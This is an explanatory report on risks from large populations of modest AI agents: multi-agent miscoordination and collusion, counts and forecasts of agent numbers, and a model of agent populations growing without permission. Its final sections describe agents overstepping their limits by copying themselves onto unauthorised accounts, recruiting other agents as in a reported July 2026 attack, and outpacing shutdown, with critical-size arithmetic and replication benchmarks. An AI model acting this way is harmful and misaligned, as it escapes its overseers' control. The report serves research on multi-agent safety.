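# Risks from large populations of modestly capable AI agents

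## Many modest agents or one superintelligence

The risks from large populations of AI agents come from the number of agents or how they affect one another, rather than from the power of any single agent. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. Today it is usually a large language model with software around it. Most writing on AI safety has instead concerned a single system so capable that nobody could stop it.

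*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces that older picture from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, through Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence, a machine that surpasses people at achieving its aims, whose aim is to make paper clips. The machine works out that people might switch it off, and that their bodies contain atoms it could use, so it plans for a world without them. The story assumes that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and that almost every goal gives a reason to stay switched on and clear away obstacles. It also assumes that the machine has what Bostrom called an "enormous intellectual advantage", without which people could unplug it.

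In a large population of modest agents, no single agent has the advantage a superintelligence would have. Each one books travel, fixes code or negotiates prices, and its owner could switch it off. Any harm comes from their combined behavior. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant feared that "we're just going to lose track/control of the complex system" that millions of agents would form. Another worried less about a sudden takeoff by the first very capable AI than about many cooperating systems outpacing human oversight. These remarks show that some specialists hold this view, but not how many.

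Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, which happen abruptly, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes it to collapse. This distinction concerns the speed of the harm rather than the number of systems causing it, though the two are easy to confuse. They can vary separately, since many trading programs could wreck a market in an afternoon and a single system could do its damage over decades.

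Whether safety researchers expect many modest agents or one superintelligence affects what they build. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) points out that developers designed most current safety methods for one powerful system. These methods include training a model on people's ratings of its answers and reading its written reasoning for signs of trouble. They suit a company that can examine its product before release, but are less suited to a network that no company designed. The paper's main concern is one such case, a "patchwork AGI" in which general intelligence appears in the network before any one agent has it.

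### Agents, populations and modest capability

A system is more autonomous the longer it runs, and the wider the range of actions it takes, before a person checks it. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe intelligent agents as systems that perceive their environment, act by themselves for a period and recognise when to hand control back to a human. At the end of 2025, they knew of no software agent that set its own goals without some overall goal from its developers. So an "autonomous" agent ordinarily means one that chooses its own steps.

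A population is all the agents that share an environment, such as a market or a computer network, whoever owns them and whether or not they cooperate. A swarm is a group within a population whose members coordinate, like the OpenAI agents that shared a message board during the July 2026 attack on outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count active AI systems rather than machines or stored copies, and treat a controller and its subagents as one unit when they act as one system. By that rule, the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on a single mathematical problem in 2026 might count as 10,000 units or as one, depending on how tightly a controller directed them.

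An agent is modestly capable if it can do many ordinary tasks but could not cause a catastrophe alone. This standard is relative and moves quickly, so an unremarkable agent of late 2026 would have been exceptional a year earlier. Evaluators often measure a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models had horizons below three hours on software tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI*, updated in September 2026, puts the horizon of one closed model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

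The companies that develop the newest abilities also don't keep them to themselves for long. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took to match earlier scores from the proprietary leaders, and on December 3 put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177. Mozilla puts the lag in task length at about 4.4 months. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where the stakes are perhaps highest. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model matched the closed models of half a year earlier. A very large number of cheap agents will probably be able to do by winter what only a few companies' systems can do this spring.

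An agent's ability also varies from task to task. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work and concluded that they could not yet automate that work. Yet they also report that within six months the best models had gone from struggling with a difficult strategy video game to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. The danger an ability poses also depends on the defences it meets. An agent that can find holes in five-year-old software threatens a hospital that never updates its machines, but is close to harmless where defenders run the same model and patch what it finds. "Modest" therefore means that the rest of the world can cope with any one such agent, not that the agent is weak.

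One reason to expect many modest agents is economic. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a frontier model costs too much for the great majority of tasks, so businesses often pick a cheaper one that is good enough, and demand leads to a large variety of specialised agents.

### History of the idea

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued against the assumption that advanced AI must take the form of one self-improving agent. Drexler expected a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded job such as translating a text, designing a part or developing new services. Much of the argument was reassuring. People in the field had tended to treat any collection of rational agents as one big agent with one big plan, and Drexler called the case for this extraordinarily weak. There is no standard way to add up the goals of separate agents, and rational agents can interact in ways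 that leave them all worse off than they might have been. A person can also put a question to one agent or to its competitor, which is impossible if they are really a single mind.

If a set of agents isn't one agent, nobody, human or machine, is necessarily steering it. Drexler thought that "unintended, perverse interactions" among some services would probably be routine. He took comfort in thinking that researchers would get used to them through experience, rather than face one overwhelming machine unprepared.

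Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler, wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that its ideas were important but many of its conclusions doubtful. Ngo presented another version in the 2020 essay *AGIs as collectives*, which first used the phrase "population AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system able to do any task that people routinely do.) Ngo observed that the threat to chimpanzees came from millions of humans building up a culture together, not from one human clever enough to take over the world. Anyone who trains an AGI will have strong reasons to run many copies of it and let them share what they learn.

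Ngo's collective is much stronger than a crowd of modest agents, since every member is generally intelligent and may have large ambitions of its own. Ngo did not conclude that the collective would be more dangerous than a single system of equal ability, and found it unclear which to prefer if both were trained the same way. Differences in members' goals might make the group less single-minded, but competition among members might also push the group in a dangerous direction.

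*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) takes the most pessimistic view of the three. Critch tells several versions of a story in which companies automate their management because their rivals do, trade more and more with one another, and eventually use up resources that people need to live. Managers lose their jobs first in one version and engineers in another, but the ending is the same. Critch compares this process to a group walking to a restaurant: if one walker is distracted, the others keep going and the straggler soon catches up. Correcting or shutting down one AI system or one company may therefore change little, so Critch wants work on the competitive pressure alongside work on individual systems. The stories are not evidence, and as Critch more or less concedes, they persuade readers who already find the market forces in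 them realistic.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The fullest catalogue so far comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, for which Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sorted the dangers by two questions: whether people want the agents to cooperate, and whether the agents have the same goals. (The field is small. Kasirzadeh is among the 44 authors, and so are two of the five people who wrote *Distributional AGI Safety*, so agreement between these works counts for less than it would between strangers.)

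Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to reach it together. For example, driving is safe if everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, but deadly if some drivers do each. Game theorists call each convention an equilibrium, a set of choices, one per party, in which no party would do better by changing only its own. A situation can have several equilibria, and a bad one can be as stable as a good one. In a strictly competitive two-player game, a designer can perfect an agent in isolation because an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. This doesn't work for driving, where the safe side of the road depends on which side other drivers use.

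Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an old language model. They trained one copy to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The result shows that competent agents can miscoordinate, but it provides little evidence of how often they will, because the researchers trained the models on conflicting rules and gave them no chance to agree on one beforehand.

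Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any case in which agents with different goals reach one outcome when another would have left some of them better off and none worse off. Their definition includes lawsuits, wars and overfishing. Their low-stakes example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can decide later. This is a social dilemma because each diner gains by having such an assistant, whatever the others do, but if they all have one, nobody can get a table.

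Collusion is cooperation between parties that are supposed to compete. In 2017 many German petrol stations began to adopt software that adjusts prices automatically, and margins rose where stations had competitors. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude at drivers' expense, which could have happened without any station owner intending it.

More capable agents should ease miscoordination, since they can talk to one another and settle on a convention. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because there the trouble lies in what the agents stand to gain, and abler agents are better at gaining it. Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors, which overlap and which they do not offer as a complete list:

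- information asymmetries, where one agent knows something another doesn't;
- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures, where training or the market favours agents with bad habits;
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between agents that keep adapting to each other;
- problems of commitment and trust, which can block a bargain that would suit everyone;
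- emergent agency, where a combination of harmless parts acquires new goals or abilities;
- multi-agent security, meaning the new kinds of attack that groups of agents make possible.

Many experiments on these questions use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn in one environment and each is rewarded when it does well. The best behaviour for each agent changes as the others learn, and it can be hard to tell whose action earned a reward. The agents in these experiments are often very simple. Hammond and colleagues noted in early 2025 that methods for getting such agents to cooperate by rewarding one another had not yet carried over to agents based on language models.

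### A test for harms that belong to the population

Hammond and colleagues left out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. A slightly stricter rule is more useful for sorting cases, and it counts a failure mode as distinct to populations if it can occur when every agent passes its own tests and changes with the number of agents or the links between them.

"Changes" has to mean more than "adds up". Let H(N) be the expected harm from N agents. If the agents simply add up, then H(N) = N × H(1), and the harm per agent is the same for ten agents as for a million. In a distinct failure, H(1) is close to zero, and the harm per agent changes with the number of agents or with which agents deal with each other. The test covers decreases in harm per agent as well as increases.

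AI agents can cause congestion together even if each one passes its tests. In a town with 20 restaurants of 15 tables each, an assistant might book one table at every restaurant for Saturday, let its user choose on the day, and cancel the other 19. It would pass any reasonable test, because the user gets dinner, the cancellations go through, and it breaks no rules. With ten such assistants in town, every restaurant still has five free tables. Fifteen of them take all 300 tables for 15 parties, and the sixteenth party finds the town full. Requiring a deposit on each booking would probably solve the problem without changing any assistant's code.

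A thousand copies of a faulty agent, acting separately, do not pass the test, because they only multiply the harm that one copy does. If a bookkeeping agent pays one invoice in 200 twice, and a thousand firms each run it on their own accounts, the total loss is a thousand times larger than at one firm and might well make the news. But a trial on a few thousand invoices would have exposed the fault, fixing the program would fix every copy, and no firm loses more because the others use it.

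A defect that is an ordinary product fault when agents act separately can become a population-level failure when their actions affect one another. If a thousand copies of a faulty trading agent all sell the same share in the same minute, each sale lowers the price for the rest, so the loss per agent depends on how many there are. Hammond and colleagues classify such correlated failures under network effects and warn that errors acceptable in isolation can compound in a network.

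Several recent works rely on the same distinction. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists some multi-agent risks that are absent when agents run alone. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) gives the example of agents that would never spread misinformation individually but can still produce a cascade of false belief by passing messages along. Darius and colleagues make the general point that a system can behave badly even when every component behaves well.

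Whether booking 20 tables hurts anyone depends on how many other assistants do it, and inspecting one assistant cannot reveal that number. A sceptic can answer that the restaurant assistant was inconsiderate all along and passed only because its tests were poor. This is partly right, because a developer who forbids mass booking has fixed the problem for that developer's own assistants. But to detect the harm, a better test would have to run the assistant alongside the right number of others. Crawley and Tanaka, who write about populations that can add to their own numbers, argue that attacking a small group of agents to look for weaknesses cannot guarantee the safety of a larger one, because the larger group may be able to do things that the small one could not.

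## How many agents there are and how many are forecast

Nobody has a full count of the AI agents now in use. Companies publish figures for their own products, but some count accounts, some weekly users, and some downloads. None of these figures measures how many agents are running at a given moment.

### Counts in late 2026

Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can browse the web, send email and book travel, on September 8, 2026. By October 21, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. A quarter of them, about 2.5 million people, used it daily. Earlier counts also depended on who was counted as a user. On October 1, Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*, reported more than 5 million downloads and more than 3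 million weekly users. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which drew on internal data, reported that over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week and over 4 million used it in some way.

OpenAI's rival product, Dots, launched in September for subscribers to the expensive Pro plan. On December 2 the company extended it to the cheaper Plus plan and to business plans. It also turned Dots on by default for large organisations, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. A default setting can add many agents to a count even if they are never given any work.

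Counting users can also understate the number of agents. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users in June for Codex, its coding and office-work agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that each week more than 10% of users manage three or more Codex agents at the same time. OpenAI's run of 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem would add almost nothing to a count of customers.

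Longer jobs also raise the number of agents running at once, even if nobody new signs up. That number equals the jobs started per hour multiplied by the hours each job lasts. If people start 1,000 jobs an hour and each takes six minutes, 100 agents are running at any moment. If each takes three hours, 3,000 are running. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual users who had given Codex at least one task that would take a skilled person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. An agent may finish such a task much faster than a person would, so the number running has probably grown less than tenfold.

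For businesses, the usual measure is the share of firms that have adopted agents. IDC's *Agent Adoption* (2025), from a market research company that sells its work to the technology industry, reported that 40% of US enterprises and 27% of Chinese ones had put agents into production. By this measure, a firm with one help-desk agent counts the same as a bank with thousands. Downloads are an even worse guide to the number of agents. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported nearly 70 million downloads of Google's toolkit for building agents, but a developer can download it many times and never release an agent.

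Automated web traffic is an unreliable measure of the number of agents because it counts requests to websites. Those requests also come from search-engine crawlers and price scrapers, most of which only repeat a fixed routine. One shopping agent may load 50 pages where a person would load five, so automated traffic can rise while the number of agents stays the same. Traffic can also fall while the number of agents grows, if agents deal with each other without loading web pages. Osmonbekov reports that Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let a customer's agent deal directly with a shop's agent.

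### Why cheap agents multiply

A person or firm will give a task to an agent only if the result is worth more than the computing costs. OpenAI gives the example of a dot that notices a recently bought television selling for $300 less and asks the shop to refund the difference. If one purchase in a hundred leads to such a refund, watching a purchase is worth $3 on average. A few weeks of checking would lose money if it cost $10 with the best model, but if it cost $1 with a small model, it would be worth doing for every purchase. A lower price therefore leads people to give agents work that nobody was doing before, as well as making existing work cheaper.

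Tomašev and colleagues used this reasoning in *Distributional AGI Safety* to predict a large variety of cheap, specialised agents. Companies' current products are consistent with this prediction. Pichai described "tons of demand" for Google's cheaper Flash models because of their balance of performance and cost. Rijo (2026) notes in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that free accounts have had only Flash-Lite since October 9, while consumers need a paid plan to use the newer Gemini 4 Argon. Meta likewise plans to charge for Muse only when people want more use or more advanced models. If these policies last, the most common agents will tend to run on the weaker models.

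The release of Dots follows the same pattern. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the amount of computing Dots need as one reason for the limited launch, and that the company credits efficiency gains for the wider release. None of this establishes that a frontier model costs more than *most* tasks are worth, which would take a survey of tasks and their value. Sales of small models show only that many customers find them good enough.

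### The arithmetic of a fleet

The amount of text that AI models produce gives a rough check on how many agents can be running. Models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of text somewhat shorter than a word. If T is the number of tokens that all agents write per second, and r is the number that one working agent writes per second, then the number of agents working at once is

N = T / r.

Rijo reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Google's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute (about 533 million a second) for outside developers and other users of its APIs, up from 7 billion a minute a year earlier. If agents had written all those tokens at 50 a second each, about 10.7 million agents would have been running at once.

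The true number must be much lower, because "processing" includes the text a model reads, and many requests come from chatbots and other software. Google's total doesn't give separate figures for these, so the rest of the calculation depends on assumptions. Suppose models write one token for every nine they read, and half of the writing is for agents. Then T is 26.7 million tokens a second, and about 530,000 agents are working on Google's models at any moment.

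Price affects N through T. If customers spend S dollars a second on tokens that agents write, at p dollars per token, then T = S / p and N = S / (p × r). In the table, price and speed change tenfold while spending stays the same.

| Case | Tokens written per second, all agents | Tokens per second, one agent | Agents working at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 26.7 million | 50 | 530,000 |
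| Price falls tenfold | 267 million | 50 | 5.3 million |
| Price rises tenfold | 2.67 million | 50 | 53,000 |
| Agents run ten times faster | 26.7 million | 500 | 53,000 |
| Agents run ten times slower | 26.7 million | 5 | 5.3 million |
| Price falls tenfold and agents run ten times faster | 267 million | 500 | 530,000 |

Running agents faster reduces their number but not the total amount they do. The 53,000 fast agents in the fourth row write as much per hour as the 530,000 in the first, and could presumably book as many restaurant tables. The last row has as many agents as the first, but they do ten times as much. For many of the harms in question, total actions per hour may matter more than the number of agents.

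A tenfold fall in price is plausible. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient, according to the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. Spending would probably rise, since lower prices make more tasks worth doing. Hardware is the main constraint. Pichai told investors in July that Google remained "supply constrained", and a company short of chips cannot serve ten times the demand even if customers would pay for it.

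Most agents also spend most of their time waiting for a reply, a price change or a new instruction. If the average agent works for one minute in every hundred, then when 530,000 agents are working, 53 million are switched on. This is a large part of why counts of accounts and counts of running agents differ so much.

### The forecasts and who made them

The best-known forecast is 1.3 billion agents by 2028. It comes from a May 2025 IDC study that Microsoft (2025) sponsored and then showed to customers on a slide about the future of their firms. Windows Central's *Microsoft doubles down on agentic AI* reports the same figure alongside the launch of Agent 365, a Microsoft product for managing agents. A higher forecast makes customers seem to need this product more.

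In December 2025, IDC used a new model of its own to project more than 1 billion active agents by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. Perilli (2026) repeated the figures to clients the following spring in *Preparing for the Agent Economy*. IDC's earlier forecast, which Microsoft paid for, projected more agents a year sooner. The difference may come from a change in what IDC counts as an agent. IDC has its own interest here, because its article urges technology suppliers to prepare for the surge, and those suppliers buy its research.

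The forecast implies that about 25 million agents were active in 2025. This is the closest figure to a world total, though it comes from a model, not a census. IDC also projects 217 billion actions and 3.7 trillion "tokens/calls" a day in 2029, at a cost of over $68 billion a year. Divided among a billion active agents, that is 217 actions and 3,700 tokens a day for each agent, at about $68 a year. An agent writing 50 tokens a second would produce its daily 3,700 in 74 seconds, so on average fewer than 900,000 of the billion would be working at any one moment.

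IDC's token figure is hard to believe. It allows about 17 tokens per action, roughly a dozen words, but an agent usually has to read a page or a file before it can do anything useful. Google's traffic in the third quarter of 2026 was about 46 trillion tokens a day, 12 times what IDC expects from all the world's agents in 2029. Much of that traffic has nothing to do with agents, and IDC's unit may mix tokens with simple requests from one program to another. Even so, either IDC has greatly underestimated how much agents will read and write, or most of its billion agents are very simple programs that would hardly meet this report's definition of an agent.

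The heads of the companies selling agents give similar numbers. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday". He gave no date, so the forecast can't be proven wrong. Zuckerberg said that Meta is building enough capacity to serve more than a billion people within a few years. Both were speaking as sellers, but Meta is backing its forecast with money. It expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, for Muse and everything else it runs.

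Forecasts of how much agents will buy and sell are harder to determine, but Meta's plans imply one. Meta intends to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale. Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more per user than Meta's other apps, which earn several hundred dollars a year from each American. If the fee were 5%, earning $300 from one person would require $6,000 of purchases through Muse each year. The average purchase so far is over $200, so that would be about 30 purchases, which is a lot for one person but possible for an agent that also books the family's travel. Some users will pay Meta directly, which would reduce the purchases needed. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, was more cautious and said that adoption among businesses "will likely be uneven".

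None of these forecasts has reached its target date. The earliest is IDC's prediction that by 2027 the world's 2,000 largest companies will use ten times as many agents, with a thousand times the load of tokens and calls. For now, one can only compare growth rates. IDC's forecast of 40 times as many agents in 2029 as in 2025 requires the number to grow about 2.5-fold each year. Google's token traffic more than quadrupled in the past year, and the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in six months. Both rates are faster than the forecast requires, but they come from leading companies in a young market, and neither measures the number of agents.

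### Sandbox economies

How much a billion agents could disturb everyone else depends partly on where they trade. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. In one of its examples, two people's assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One assistant gives way and is paid by the other in a currency made for agents, which it can spend later on something its user wants more.

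Tomašev and colleagues classify economies of AI agents, which they call sandboxes, on two axes. The first is whether people design the economy deliberately or it emerges as a side effect of many firms adopting agents. The second is permeability, which is how much the sandbox and the human economy outside it affect each other. A research simulation with play money and a public market built for agents to trade in dollars are both planned, but the simulation is almost sealed while the market is permeable. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an unplanned, fully permeable sandbox is just agents taking part in the ordinary economy, but they keep the word because it draws attention to the alternatives. They also accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless, since its agents could never buy anything that a person wanted.

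They warn that, unless something changes, the world is heading for a vast agent economy that is accidental and probably leaky. No single party decides how leaky it is. A firm that kept its own agents behind a barrier would lose business to rivals and do little to seal off the whole economy, so an effective barrier requires many firms to act together. In a leaky economy, a crisis among agents can spread to people. Their main precedent is the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in US share prices, though most prices recovered the same afternoon.

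Events since then mostly support the warning about leaks. Muse spends real money, partly through a service that connects to users' bank accounts. Credit limits are a small barrier between agents and the human economy, and in Muse's first week Meta had to ask Stripe, which processes the payments, to raise its limits because people were buying more than expected. OpenAI has kept one barrier, which is that users must approve purchases made through its Wallet feature. The "accidental" half of the prediction is less well supported, because Meta is deliberately designing a standard with retailers, although it is meant to let agents trade more easily with the outside world.

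### From numbers to harm

The forecasts are most useful for judging scale and how densely agents might interact. The number of possible pairs among N agents is N(N − 1)/2, so 40 times as many agents means about 1,600 times as many pairs, though most of those pairs will never interact. Forecasting the actual density would require counting agents' interactions with each other separately from those with people and ordinary software. IDC's figure of 217 actions a day combines them all.

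Neither the current number of agents nor the forecast number determines how much harm they will do. In the notation introduced earlier, a forecast gives N but not H(N). For example, someone could forecast the exact number of restaurant-booking assistants in a town without knowing whether its restaurants charge deposits, which would keep the assistants from booking every table.

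## When a population of agents could grow by itself

Forecasts of a billion agents assume that people decide how many to run. Agents might also add to their own numbers without permission, either by starting more agents on computers or accounts they have no right to use, or by recruiting agents that are already running, as happened in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. They could do this because extra agents would help them reach a goal somebody gave them, even if they had no drive to reproduce.

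A population of agents grows only if its members copy themselves faster than they stop working. Agents stop working when their computing budget runs out, their access expires, or somebody finds them and shuts them down. If 100 agents make five copies in a week and ten agents stop working, the population falls to 95.

Crawley and Tanaka turned this accounting into a mathematical model in October 2026. They call it a "toy theory", meant to make the assumptions explicit rather than to predict exactly what real agents will do. The model counts only the running agents that take part in the expansion, which may be a small fraction of all the agents a company runs.

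### Agents working separately

The simplest version of the model has five quantities:

- N, the number of agents taking part;
- τ (tau), the average time that one attempt to add agents takes;
- q, the chance that a single agent's attempt succeeds;
- κ (kappa), the average number of agents that a success adds;
- μ (mu), the fraction of existing agents that stop working during one interval of length τ.

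In each interval N agents add κqN others, and μN stop working. The expected change is therefore

N(κq − μ).

The population grows if the success rate q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller. Suppose each success adds one agent (κ = 1) and a fifth of the agents stop working in each interval (μ = 0.2), so the break-even success rate is 20%. If agents succeed 10% of the time, 1,000 of them add 100 and lose 200, while 10,000 add 1,000 and lose 2,000. The starting number doesn't affect whether the population grows. If agents succeed 30% of the time, a population of any size grows by about 10% per interval and doubles in about seven intervals.

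Growth of this kind is dangerous, but a developer could detect it by measuring one agent's success rate and prevent it by changing that agent, so it isn't a population-level failure. The developer would also need an estimate of μ/κ, which is harder to get because it depends on other people's defences.

These figures are averages, and chance matters more when a population is small. In the standard model of random births and deaths, if agents are added 1.5 times as fast as they are lost, a population that starts with one agent still dies out two-thirds of the time. With ten founders, it dies out less than 2% of the time. Ecologists who study invasive species use the term "propagule pressure" for the number of arrivals and how often they come.

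### Agents working together

In the second version of the model, the N agents make one joint attempt in each interval, dividing the work and sharing what they find. The chance of success is now p(N), because it depends on how many take part. If the attempt succeeds, it adds κ agents for every member of the group, so the expected change is

N[κp(N) − μ].

The break-even success rate, p_crit, is still μ/κ. But a larger group may now reach it when a smaller one doesn't.

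To work out how p(N) rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. Looking one step further ahead multiplies the number of paths by B, so the work grows very quickly. The benefit grows slowly, because each extra step rescues only a fixed proportion of the cases that would otherwise fail, at a rate they call ρ (rho). If N agents can do N times the useful work of one, then

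p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N / N_ref)^(−β).

Here N_ref is the size of a group that somebody has tested, p_ref is that group's success rate, and β (beta) is the "collaboration gain", equal to ρ divided by the natural logarithm of B. Doubling the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical size:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref) / (1 − p_crit)]^(1/β).

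The population declines below this size and grows above it. The formula applies only if κ is greater than μ, since otherwise losses would match or exceed additions even if every attempt succeeded.

In the paper's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10% of the time but need 20% to break even. The collaboration gain is 0.035, so each doubling of the group removes only about 2.4% of the remaining failures. The critical size is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463. The table uses the same values as before, κ = 1 and μ = 0.2.

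| Agents | Chance of success | Expected additions per interval | Expected losses per interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 15.6% | 15.6 | 20 |
| 463 | 20.0% | 93 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 221 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | 2,816 | 2,000 |

The laboratory would see the number of its agents fall from 16 and might reasonably call the model safe, even though a population of 1,000 agents with the same ability would grow. If a company ran 10,000 agents and one in twenty joined such an effort, those 500 would already exceed the threshold.

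Crawley and Tanaka chose these numbers for illustration, and the critical size is very sensitive to them because the formula raises a ratio to the power 1/β, which here is about 29. If defenders removed 25% of the agents in each interval instead of 20%, the critical size would rise from 463 to about 2,900. At 30% it would be about 21,000. Slightly better defences could therefore make a big difference, but nobody can calculate a real threshold from rough guesses.

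### The Allee effect

Ecologists call this pattern an Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee. In 1932 Allee and a colleague, Bowen, found that goldfish in water poisoned with colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. The experiment measured survival rather than breeding, so it showed that company can help but not that a population needs a minimum size. *Optimal dispersal in ecological dynamics with Allee effect in metapopulations* distinguishes a weak Allee effect, in which members do better in a larger population but there is no minimum size, from a strong one, in which a population that starts below a certain size goes extinct. The cause can be as simple as difficulty finding a mate.

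Crawley and Tanaka's threshold is a strong Allee effect. If real agents had one, it would worry defenders but also help them, because they wouldn't have to find every agent. Once they pushed the population below the critical size, it would decline by itself. Something like this may have happened, unintentionally, to the cod off Newfoundland, which have not recovered despite 30 years of greatly reduced fishing. *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod* (Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen, 2022) reports strong evidence of Allee effects there.

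The effect is harder to find in nature than theory suggests. Terui, Miyazaki and colleagues (2015), in *A cryptic Allee effect*, noted that field studies had produced inconsistent results, and suggested that differences between places might be hiding it. Adding more individuals also stops helping at some point. *The Chicago school of ecology’s evolutionary superorganism and the clements-wright connection* describes Allee's example of fruit flies, which cannot control the growth of the yeast they eat when there are too few flies, and run out of food when there are too many.

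### How well the assumptions hold

The threshold depends heavily on how many agents a success adds. Because a joint success adds κ agents for every member, 463 agents gain 29 times as much from it as 16 do. This would be realistic if every member could use the same discovery to add agents. If a success instead added 16 agents regardless of the group's size, the 463 agents in the example would add about three per interval and lose 93, and no group larger than 16 would ever gain as many agents as it lost.

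Crawley and Tanaka also assume that large and small groups lose the same fraction of their members. A large group is probably easier to notice, so it may lose a larger fraction. If the loss rate had reached 30% by the time there were 463 agents, the group would need about 21,000 to break even, and by then the rate might have risen again. But if defenders can remove only a limited number of agents a day, a large group would lose a smaller fraction than a small one.

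Another assumption is that there are always more computers, accounts and agents to take over. This is reasonable for a small group on a large network, but it cannot hold indefinitely, so the model is more useful for describing how growth might start than how far it would go.

Crawley and Tanaka test what happens if N agents do less than N times the useful work of one. If agents duplicate some of each other's work, so that useful work grows as N^0.72, the critical size rises from 463 to about 1,714. If everything has to pass through one coordinator with limited capacity, the critical size is about 550, but no group of any size would grow if the collaboration gain were below about 0.026. If agents in large groups interfere with each other, as Allee's fruit flies did, only groups of about 761 to 2,610 grow. This last result assumes that agents can't avoid the interference, but they presumably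 could by splitting into smaller teams.

The published data don't show which version is right. OpenAI reported results for its model GPT-5.6 Sol on a cybersecurity benchmark with 1, 4 and 16 agents, at five levels of reasoning effort. Crawley and Tanaka's formula fits these results with collaboration gains from 0.025 to 0.069. In their example, that range would put the critical size between about 88 and 1,780. Each fit has only three data points, so many other curves would fit equally well but diverge beyond 16 agents. The benchmark also tests whether agents can exploit a known software flaw, not whether they can add working agents. Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a check that the data don't contradict the model. They also cite an experiment in which success kept rising up to 1,024 agents, but that was on software tasks.

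### What replication tests have found

Replication tests mostly measure the success rate, q, under conditions that researchers have made easier than real ones. They provide much less evidence about losses.

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to replicate itself, such as obtaining computing power, without having it attempt replication in the real world. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* reports that success on AISI's simplified tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% by mid-2025. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI said that several of these abilities were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments, and it considered real-world replication unlikely at the time.

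Two other tests show how much the results depend on the definition of replication. In *SOCK* (2025), eight models completed 26 of 40 model-task combinations, but the easiest form of success is copying a file within the same computer. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) measures inclination more than ability. It gives agents ordinary jobs, such as keeping an online service running under heavy load, and records whether they decide to copy themselves to do it.

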